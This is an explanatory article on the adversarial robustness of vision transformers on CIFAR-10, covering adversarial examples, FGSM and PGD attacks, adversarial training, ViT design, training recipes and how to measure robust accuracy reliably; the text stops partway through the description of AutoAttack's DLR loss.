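# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers on CIFAR-10: architecture, training and the representational compression hypothesis

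## Background: adversarial examples, vision transformers and CIFAR-10

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Accurate classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are.

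Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could change a neural network's output by altering an image in ways a person can hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples and managed to make one for every network they studied and every image they tried. Many of these examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images. Researchers now call this attack transfer, and it made adversarial examples hard to dismiss as an accident of one training run.

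Adversarial robustness matters most obviously for security, because someone may profit from making a spam filter or a road-sign reader fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that a deliberate attacker is useful for measuring worst-case behavior. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas an attacker searches for the fault directly.

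Early work on adversarial examples in images mostly concerned convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. In 2020 a team at Google introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Researchers have since tested adversarial attacks on it, often using CIFAR-10, a small, older image dataset.

### The CIFAR-10 dataset

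Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, they developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, and it became a widely used classification benchmark later. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* explains that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The dataset is split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class.

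Each CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel is stored as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, making 3,072 numbers in all. Most papers divide these numbers by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1.

Robustness researchers adopted CIFAR-10 for practical reasons. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses it because it was already the most popular dataset for work on adversarial examples, good defences for ImageNet (over a million larger pictures in 1,000 classes) were then out of reach, and training on CIFAR-10 takes far less compute. The saving matters because the standard defence multiplies the compute needed for training several times over. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then introduced a public leaderboard that ranks defended models under identical attacks, and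 its CIFAR-10 ranking became the one that papers report most.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over well to larger ones, because gradient-based attacks appear to become easier to detect as resolution rises.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write an image as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, its true class as $y$, and the network's score for class $c$ as $f(x)_c$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length. In the definition that Croce and colleagues use, the attack succeeds when

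$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The first condition says that the highest score goes to a wrong class. The second keeps the problem meaningful: researchers choose $\Delta$ so that $x+\delta$ still belongs to class $y$. Without it an attacker could paste a picture of a truck over a frog and claim a success. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result would not be an image at all.

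Some papers define adversarial examples using only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, while others, as Carlini and colleagues point out, accept any nearby image that receives a different label. The core definition has barely changed in over a decade, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the same two conditions, a small distance and a wrong output.

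"Small" needs a measure of size, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all values. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

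The two budgets permit different attacks. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can change a single colour value by half its range, or spread the change evenly at a little over 2/255 per value. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the budget.

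These norms do not match human perception. Shifting a picture one pixel to the left makes no meaningful difference to a person but can produce a large ℓ2 distance. Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited but argue that a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, although withstanding the small changes is much weaker evidence that it will withstand the realistic ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* objects that the standard attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot its images almost perfectly. This objection is fair for a deployed system with a detector in front of it, but weaker when the aim is to compare two networks under the same perturbation budget.

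### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs one line of algebra. Take a linear classifier, which computes its score as a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the $n$ input values. Change the input by $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so that every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score. Then

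$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = w^\top x + \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\varepsilon n = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \approx 96$. Changes too faint to notice thus shift the score by 96 times the size of an average weight.

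Random noise of the same strength does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal size and each input value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift in the output is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 1.7 times the average weight. The chosen change produces a shift about 55 times as large. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About half of the digits were still classified correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

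Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the argument to hold. They supported this claim with an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces $w$ with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. A single step along the signs of the gradient, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled images, gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87% on CIFAR-10. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as generally accepted.

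*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later traced how a network behaves along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many linear pieces of the network's function, typically more than a line in a random direction did, which contradicts the linear explanation's assumption that the network is linear in that neighbourhood. The explanation still shows why high-dimensional inputs make attacks easier, but not what makes one deep network easier to fool than another.

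### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If a network is only roughly linear, one big step along the gradient can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ones and looks again after each. The form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

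Here $L$ is the loss, θ is the network's weights, α is the step size, and $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps. The attack starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the permitted range. The attack repeats this a fixed number of times. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from the original image.

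Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The seven steps could change a pixel value by up to 14, but the projection limits the total change to 8. This is called a white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same picture, found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. This has not been proven. The usual test today, AutoAttack, combines two variants of PGD with two attacks of other kinds.

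The same paper turned the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

PGD approximately solves the attacker's inner maximization, and the weight updates carry out the outer minimization. For each batch, the training program attacks every image using the network's current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

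On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Under ordinary training, their widened network reached 95.2% on unaltered images. The defence worked, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

### Convolutional networks

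That network was a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and the layer reuses them at all 1,024 positions.

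This design builds two assumptions into the network before training. First, each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. Second, the weights are the same at every position, so shifting a pattern in the image shifts the response to it in the feature map, a property called translation equivariance. A network that has learned to detect a wheel in the lower left can therefore detect one in the lower right without further examples.

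A ResNet adds the input of each group of layers to that group's output, which makes deep stacks easier to train. A WideResNet does the same with more filters per layer. These are the convolutional networks that most robustness studies on CIFAR-10 compare with vision transformers.

### A vision transformer, step by step

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, by then the dominant design in language processing, to images by using patches in place of words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into square patches of side $P$, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For a CIFAR-10 image, 4×4 patches give $32 \times 32 / 16 = 64$ patches, each with $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$ colour values. Patches of 16×16 would give only 4, leaving the later layers very little to compare. Dosovitskiy and colleagues avoided this by enlarging the images, by default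 to 384×384 when adapting a model to a new dataset, which gives 576 patches of 16×16.

**Embedding.** The network multiplies each patch's 48 values by the same learned matrix to get a vector of length $D$, the patch's token. $D$ is 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the original paper. The network also adds a learned vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 65 tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image and collects information for the final decision.

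**Position embeddings.** The tokens do not yet encode where each patch was in the image, so the network adds a learned vector to each token, with a separate vector for each position in the sequence. Without these vectors, shuffling the patches would not change the prediction.

**Self-attention.** Each token produces three shorter vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The layer compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

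$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the short vectors. The softmax function turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1, so each token's output is a weighted average over all 65 tokens, near and far alike. ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, called heads, side by side in each layer, then joins their outputs and maps them back to length 768. Each head fills a table of $65 \times 65 = 4{,}225$ weights. Had the network treated single pixels as tokens, the table would have over a million entries, which is the main reason for cutting patches in the first place.

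**The MLP block.** After attention has moved information between tokens, a two-layer network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, using the same weights for every token. In ViT-Base, it widens each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and narrows the vector back to 768. As in a ResNet, the input of each attention and MLP block is added to its output. The tokens are also rescaled before each block to keep the numbers in a steady range. ViT-Base stacks twelve of these attention-and-MLP layers and has 86 million weights in total.

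After the last layer, the network keeps only the class token's vector. The classification head, a single matrix, turns that vector into ten scores.

Every step here has a gradient, so PGD runs on a vision transformer exactly as it does on a ResNet.

### What a transformer has to learn from data

A vision transformer builds in very few assumptions about images compared with a convolutional network. Cutting the image into patches relies on neighbouring pixels being related, and the MLP treats all patches alike. But attention spans the whole image from the first layer, and the position embeddings start training with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from examples.

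Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that trained vision transformers had learned spatial structure. Patches close together in the image had similar position embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. In the lowest layers, some attention heads attended only to a small area, much as a convolutional filter does, while others attended to most of the image.

Learning this takes a great many images. When the team trained both kinds of network on 9 million images, a ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a ViT trained on it from scratch has far fewer than it needed to overtake the ResNet. When the networks are first pretrained on about 300 million images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the choice of architecture makes little difference to accuracy on unaltered images. The largest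 ViT reached 99.5% this way, and a large ResNet reached 99.4%.

Studies disagree about whether vision transformers withstand attacks better than convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found transformers more robust, mostly on ImageNet. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found them no safer on either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. These results leave open whether vulnerability comes from the architecture or the training. A separate hypothesis attributes the vulnerability of both kinds of network to superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that a small change to one feature disturbs the reading of others.

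## Training a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 before any defence is added

Undefended vision transformers score from 78% to 99.5% on CIFAR-10's unaltered test images. Most of that spread comes from training choices, some of which also change how a network responds to weak attacks.

### Pretrained or from scratch

Fine-tuning starts with weights trained on a larger dataset, usually ImageNet, replaces the classification head with a new one that has ten outputs, and continues training on CIFAR-10. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16×16 patches) and reached 97% clean accuracy. Hassani, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers*, trained a network of the same design from random weights on CIFAR-10 alone and reached 83%.

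Pretraining accounts for only part of that 14-point gap, because the network trained from scratch had only four patches per image. *ViT-P* (2022) reports 94.02% for a ViT-Base trained from scratch with 2×2 patches, which puts the pretrained model's advantage closer to 3 points.

Fine-tuning is also quick. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) it takes 50 epochs (passes through the training set), against 300 for training from scratch. Training from scratch suits controlled experiments better because the researcher knows exactly which images the network was trained on, can train a ResNet on the same ones, and can change the architecture freely, even to one with no published pretrained weights, such as a network with an extra narrow layer. It can also take little compute. The six-layer transformer in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026)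 trained for 200 epochs in about two hours on one GPU.

### Patch size and image size

Patches of 4×4 pixels are the usual compromise between accuracy and computation. Smaller patches give the network more tokens and finer detail. Hassani and colleagues trained a seven-layer transformer with under 4 million parameters at three patch sizes. Accuracy rose from 78.45% with 16×16 patches to 89.10% with 8×8 and 93.57% with 4×4, while computation per image rose about thirteenfold. Using 2×2 patches raises their number to 256 and enlarges each head's attention matrix from 4,225 entries to about 66,000. *Bridging the Gap Between Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found 2×2 patches more accurate than 4×4 in its own design, but recommended weighing the gain against the extra computation.

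Pretrained models raise a further problem because their patch embeddings expect 16×16 patches from 224×224 images. *Tucker Attention* (2026) uses the common solution of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 224×224. *Motivation is Something You Need* (2026) does the same even when training from scratch, with no pretrained weights to match. Enlarging adds no detail, but each 16×16 patch then covers only about 2.3×2.3 original pixels, so the effect is much like using a smaller patch.

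Enlarging the images can change what an attack budget allows. Shao and colleagues kept the images at 32×32 and shrank the pretrained patch filters to 4×4 so that their attack budget would stay comparable with other work. An enlarged image has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as the original. If the attacker works on the enlarged image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 applies to every one of these values, which helps the attacker. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, shrinks from about 2.3/255 per value to 0.33/255, which helps the network. A researcher can avoid both effects by treating the enlargement as the network's first layer and letting the attack alter only the 32×32 image.

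### Augmentation

Augmentation randomly changes the training images so that the model trains on more varied examples than the original 50,000. AutoAugment applies combinations of rotations, colour shifts and similar edits. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels.

Wu (2025), in *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10*, trained a nine-layer transformer with all of these and then removed them one at a time. Accuracy was 93.65% with the full recipe, 92.14% without AutoAugment, 92.77% without CutMix and 93.68% without Mixup. The difference from removing Mixup is well within the sampling error, which is about a quarter of a point for 10,000 test images. Less can be enough for a pretrained model, and *Tucker Attention* uses only random horizontal flips.

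### Optimiser, regularisation and length of training

Most of these recipes use AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and separately shrinks all weights a little at every step. This shrinkage, called weight decay, may affect how many dimensions a layer uses. Wu sets weight decay to 0.05, *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) to 0.1 and *ViT-P* to 0.3. The learning rate usually climbs from near zero over the first 10 to 50 epochs, then falls along a cosine curve. Some recipes also clip unusually large gradients.

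Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero during training, typically 10%. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random. Both make it harder for the network to memorise its training images. *ViT-P* shows roughly how much this tuning can help. With stronger regularisation, its ViT-Base scored 94.02%, compared with 92.41% for the best earlier result with the same model and patch size.

Longer training keeps improving accuracy well beyond 300 epochs. The best model from Hassani and colleagues reached 96.53% after 300 epochs, 97.48% after 1,500 and 98.00% after 5,000, although they also changed the position embeddings for the 5,000-epoch run.

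### Transformers designed for small datasets

That model was a compact convolutional transformer (CCT), which replaces patch cutting with a small convolutional stage. A layer of 3×3 filters passes over the image, negative responses become zero, and max pooling keeps the largest response in each small window. Every position left on the grid becomes a token. Because neighbouring windows can overlap, the tokens keep detail that straight cuts between patches would lose. At the other end of the network, CCT drops the class token and takes a weighted average of the final tokens:

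$$z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(x_L)^\top\big)\,x_L,$$

where $x_L$ holds the final tokens and $g$ is a learned linear layer that gives each token one number.

The pooling raised the seven-layer model's accuracy from 93.57% to 94.01%. A two-layer convolutional tokeniser raised it to 95.04% with nearly the same amount of computation. A one-layer tokeniser shrinks the image less and so produces more tokens. The model with this tokeniser reached 96.53% but needed about four times as much computation, so half of the total gain came with extra computation.

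In *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets*, Lee, Lee and Song (2021) kept the patches but added neighbouring pixels to each one. Their method, shifted patch tokenisation, makes four copies of the image, shifts each diagonally by half a patch, and stacks them on the original before cutting the stack into patches. A 4×4 patch then holds 240 values instead of 48, many of them from just outside its borders.

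Their second change, locality self-attention, targets attention that spreads too evenly. A token's query and key come from the same vector, so tokens tend to match themselves best. The method therefore sets each token's score with itself to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero after the softmax. It also replaces the fixed divisor $\sqrt{D_h}$ with a learned one. The learned divisor was smaller on average in trained networks, which made attention more selective. The two changes together raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.58% to 94.53%. Shifted patches alone gave 94.33%, so the new attention added only 0.20 points on this dataset.

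Later gains have been modest, and none of the results below passes the 98.00% of 2021. Wu quotes 96.41% for a transformer that follows *Depth-Wise Convolutions in Vision Transformers for Efficient Training on Small Datasets* (2024) in adding depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. In Wu's own experiments, halving the token width to 96 cut accuracy to 90.41%, and then adding a second class token raised it to 93.95%. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* trains the transformer on procedurally generated non-image data before CIFAR-10 and reports 92.81%, compared with 91.29% without this warm-up and 88.98% with a warm-up on synthetic fractal images. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) still uses CCT as a comparison model, on medical images.

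| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet | fine-tuning with augmentation | 97% | Olivier and Raj |
| CCT, 7 layers, one-layer tokeniser | AdamW, 300 epochs (5,000 in the longest run) | 96.53% (98.00%) | Hassani and colleagues |
| ViT, 9 layers (with both changes) | AdamW, 100 epochs, batch 128, learning rate 0.003, weight decay 0.05 | 93.58% (94.53%) | Lee and colleagues |
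| ViT-Base, 2×2 patches | batch 64, learning rate 0.000125, weight decay 0.3 | 94.02% | *ViT-P* |
| ViT, 9 layers, 4×4 patches | 100 epochs, batch 256, learning rate 0.002, weight decay 0.05 | 93.65% | Wu |
| ViT, default start (with warm-up on generated data) | AdamW, 300 epochs, batch 512, learning rate 0.002 | 91.29% (92.81%) | *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* |

### Effects on robustness

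None of this has produced a network that is robust at the standard attack budgets. When Olivier and Raj attacked their transformer with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy fell from 97% to 0%. They also trained a ResNet-18 with each of several augmentation schemes, and every version scored 0% at both an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

They then looked for differences that can't be seen from a score of zero. In the ℓ∞ case, their measure, adversarial sparsity, is the average number of colour values an attacker needs to control before the attack works. Random noise first moves every value up or down by the full budget, and the attacker then chooses the direction for a growing number of them. If successful perturbations were scattered at random, each additional value the attacker needed would mean that roughly half as many perturbations succeed.

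The ResNet-18 without augmentation scored 56.8, out of 3,072 values. Mixup raised the score to 71.1, and RICAP, which assembles each training picture from pieces of four others, raised it to 105. Adversarially trained networks scored above 200. Olivier and Raj conclude that augmentation by itself makes a network somewhat more robust, except for CutMix, which scored 50.8. Their ℓ2 results are less consistent, as applying Mixup to every image lowered the score. This is the cleanest evidence on augmentation because only the augmentation changed, but it comes from a convolutional network.

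For pretraining and sharpness-aware minimisation, the most detailed figures come from ImageNet. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves shift slightly:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+\nu, x, y).$$

As Shao and colleagues point out, this resembles adversarial training, but with the perturbation applied to the weights instead of the image. In a linear first layer $W$, changing the weights by $\nu = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ gives $(W+\nu)x = W(x+\delta)$, the same output as adding $\delta$ to the image $x$. Resistance to small weight changes may therefore bring some resistance to small image changes.

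Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on published ImageNet models, using 1,000 test images. These are the results for four models built on ViT-Base, with their ℓ∞ budgets converted to steps of 1/255:

| Training | Clean | 0.26/255 | 0.77/255 | 1.3/255 | 2.6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on 14 million images | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a ResNet before the transformer | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
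| ImageNet only, heavy augmentation | 81.3% | 20.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet only, SAM | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 0.1% |

SAM gives the best result at every budget, and the gain is large at 0.25/255. The two models trained only on ImageNet share the same size and training data, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between them, but they differ in augmentation as well as in the use of SAM. The ResNet front end raised clean accuracy by 8 points and lowered robust accuracy at small budgets. Designs such as CCT, which also put convolutions before the transformer, may have the same problem, but this would need to be tested on CIFAR-10.

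Evidence on whether pretraining improves robustness is mixed. Shao and colleagues conclude that pretraining on unaltered images does not. Their evidence comes from convolutional networks. Two models pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images kept 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy at 0.26/255, while two ResNets trained only on ImageNet kept 13.2% and 14.3%. Among the transformers above, however, the plain pretrained model is more robust than the one trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation. In both comparisons, the models also differ in ways other than pretraining.

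### Why a gain at 1/255 can vanish at 8/255

Let $r(x)$ be the smallest budget at which an attack on image $x$ succeeds. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which $r(x) > \varepsilon$. Write $g(x)$ for the gap between the score of the true class and that of its closest rival. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the argument about many small changes adding up gives

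$$r(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1}.$$

A training method that doubles this ratio for every image doubles the budget the network can tolerate. This raises robust accuracy substantially near the budget where most images fail, but at much larger budgets the network scores zero with or without the method.

The SAM figures are consistent with this. Interpolating between them gives about 43% accuracy at 0.5/255, close to the plain pretrained model's accuracy at half that budget, so SAM roughly doubles the perturbation the model tolerates. The plain model's tolerance would have to increase about sixfold to keep even 0.6% accuracy at 8/255, and 31-fold to keep 39.8%.

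CIFAR-10 networks tolerate somewhat larger changes but fail in the same way. Under a ten-step PGD attack, a WideResNet that Shao and colleagues tested had 77% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.26/255, 59% at 0.77/255, 8.5% at 2.6/255 and 0% at 7.7/255. A small-budget result can reveal a difference between two undefended networks if the report states the budget, but it does not show that either network would withstand the standard attack.

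### Undertrained baselines and unequal pretraining

An undertrained baseline can make almost any new method look good. *Efficient Training of Visual Transformers with Small Datasets* (2021) trained several transformers on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, was about 30 percentage points less accurate than another transformer, CvT, so it scored at most about 70%. Lee and colleagues also trained a Swin from scratch for 100 epochs, but with adjusted patches and heavy augmentation, and got 94.46%.

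This problem also affects convolutional baselines. Hassani and colleagues list a ResNet-110 at 95.08%, compared with 96.53% for their CCT. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 with the same augmentation as their transformers and it reached 96.37%, which nearly closes the gap. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same problem in its own experiment. Its method, which trains a network through a smaller set of adjustable numbers, at first appeared to beat ordinary training of a small transformer on CIFAR-10, but the advantage disappeared once the ordinary model had a closely matched training schedule.

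Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy does not fully correct for undertraining. The images an undertrained network misclassifies are probably the difficult ones, which a better network would classify correctly but only by a small margin. Leaving them out of the ratio can make the undertrained network look more robust than it is.

Unequal pretraining is harder to spot, because a results table may list only the names of the models. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT for their CIFAR-10 comparison because, they said, vision transformers hardly converge when trained directly on such small datasets. The from-scratch results above, several of them over 93%, contradict that. In their comparison, the ViT kept 62.4% accuracy at 0.77/255 and the WideResNet kept 59.2%. That 3-point lead could come from the architecture or from the extra images, unless both networks were pretrained on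 the same data or neither was pretrained.

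## Measuring robust accuracy so that the number can be trusted

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no permitted change causes an error, and nobody can try every permitted change. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no efficient method is known. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly, which may be high because the network is strong or because the attack is weak. Croce and colleagues point out that this figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a further attack can lower it but never raise it.

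The choice of attack can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a 24-layer transformer, ViT-L/16, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Its accuracy was 56.3% under FGSM, 1.2% under PGD and 0% under a PGD variant with an automatic step size. A large pretrained ResNet scored 85.2% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. FGSM alone would make the ResNet look far more robust than the transformer, even though PGD reduces the accuracy of both to almost zero.

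### What to fix and report

The first things to specify when measuring robust accuracy are the norm, the budget and the scale on which the budget applies. Most networks normalise their input by subtracting the average colour value and dividing by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. A budget of 8/255 applied after this division allows a change of only about 2/255 in the image itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) avoids the ambiguity by stating its ℓ∞ budgets on the 0 to 1 scale. The simplest safeguard is to make normalisation the network's first layer and attack the image before it is normalised.

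The attack's settings also matter. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* lists 20 PGD steps of 0.00155 each for the CIFAR-10 results above, which add up to the whole budget of 0.031. If PGD's random start puts a colour value at the lower edge of its allowed range, 20 steps can only bring it back to its value in the original image. Larger steps, or several restarts from different random points, might have removed the last 1.2% of robust accuracy.

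When an evaluation uses several attacks or restarts, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this per-image worst case rather than the lowest average accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. They also recommend reporting clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because a defence that severely reduces clean accuracy may be of no use.

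### Budgets on enlarged images

Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32×32 to 224×224 by repeating pixels turns each colour value into 49 copies. A perturbation enlarged with the image keeps the same largest entry, so its ℓ∞ norm does not change. Its ℓ2 norm becomes

$$\sqrt{49\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} = 7\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one. Smooth interpolation usually gives a factor below 7, because it averages neighbouring values.

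An attacker who works directly on the enlarged image can change all 150,528 values separately, including the 49 copies of each original value. The attacker can still reproduce any perturbation of the small image by changing all 49 copies equally, so at the same ℓ∞ budget true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. If the network is roughly linear and its gradient has the same sign at all 49 copies, changing them separately doesn't strengthen the attack. If the 49 gradients are like independent random noise, they mostly cancel when the copies must change together, and changing the copies separately makes the attack about seven times as strong.

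For its ImageNet ranking, RobustBench applies a perturbation bound of 4/255 at whatever image size a network uses. Croce and colleagues treat that size as a design choice, like the architecture. This is reasonable for ranking complete systems, but in a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10 it would mix the effect of the transformer with that of enlarging the image.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its loss function. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check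 left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving the step size, it resumes from the best image found so far.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, fails for a different reason. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that softmax assigns to it, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

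When the network is almost certain of the true class $y$, both terms of the cross-entropy gradient shrink towards zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient does not weaken the attack unless it rounds to zero. Multiplying every score by a large constant can cause this rounding without changing any prediction. For example, if all nine other classes score 10 points below the true class, $1 - p_y$ is about 0.0004, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces $1 - p_y$ to about $10^{-43}$. In single precision, $p_y$ then rounds to 1, so the computed difference is zero.

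Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

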